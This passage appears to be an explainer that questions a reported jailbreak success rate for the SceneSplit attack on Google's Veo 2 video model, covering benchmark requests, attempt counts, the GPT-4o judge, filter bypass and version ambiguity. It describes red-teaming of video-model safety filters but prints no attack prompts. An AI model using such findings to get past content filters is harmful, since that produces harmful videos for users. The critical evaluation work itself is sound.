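| 1. Which system and version? | Veo 2. Google has since released newer video models, and the figure doesn't apply to them. |
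| 2. Which requests? | 220 from T2VSafetyBench, 20 in each of 11 categories, without public figures or copyright. Some may already have been altered by earlier attacks. |
| 3. What counts as success? | A released video with a harm score of at least 60 out of 100. It need not match the request. |
| 4. How many attempts? | Up to 15 per request. With one attempt, the ASR is 42.7%. |
| 5. Compared with what? | 33.1% for unmodified prompts with one attempt, and 61.8% for RPG-RT with up to 15 modifications. |
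| 6. Who judged the videos? | GPT-4o, whose scores also guided the search. The paper gives no error rate for it. |
| 7. How large is the sampling error? | About 5.5 points either way. |
| 8. Does the figure show filter bypass? | Only in part. The paper doesn't separate blocked attempts from harmless videos, and the gain was similar on a model without filters. |
| 9. Does it show fidelity? | No. The paper reports an average similarity score, but the average includes unsuccessful videos. |
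| 10. Can an outsider check it? | Hardly. The paper prints a few blurred examples and gives no results for individual requests. |

The first question also includes whether the system is still available, which Sora 2 is not. A product name alone doesn't identify the version tested. "Kling" means version 1.0 in two of the papers and 2.1 Master in two others, and "Hailuo" means T2V-01-Director in the SceneSplit paper but Hailuo 02 in the TFM and VEIL papers. Anyone applying an old result to a current service should look up the exact version in the provider's list of models and rerun the test if the version has changed.

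With these answers, a reader can replace the headline with a claim that the evidence supports. Given up to 15 guided attempts per request, SceneSplit obtained a video that GPT-4o scored as harmful for 172 of 220 requests on Veo 2. One attempt was enough for 94 requests, and the unmodified prompts succeeded for 73. It is unknown how many of the 172 videos showed what the request asked for.
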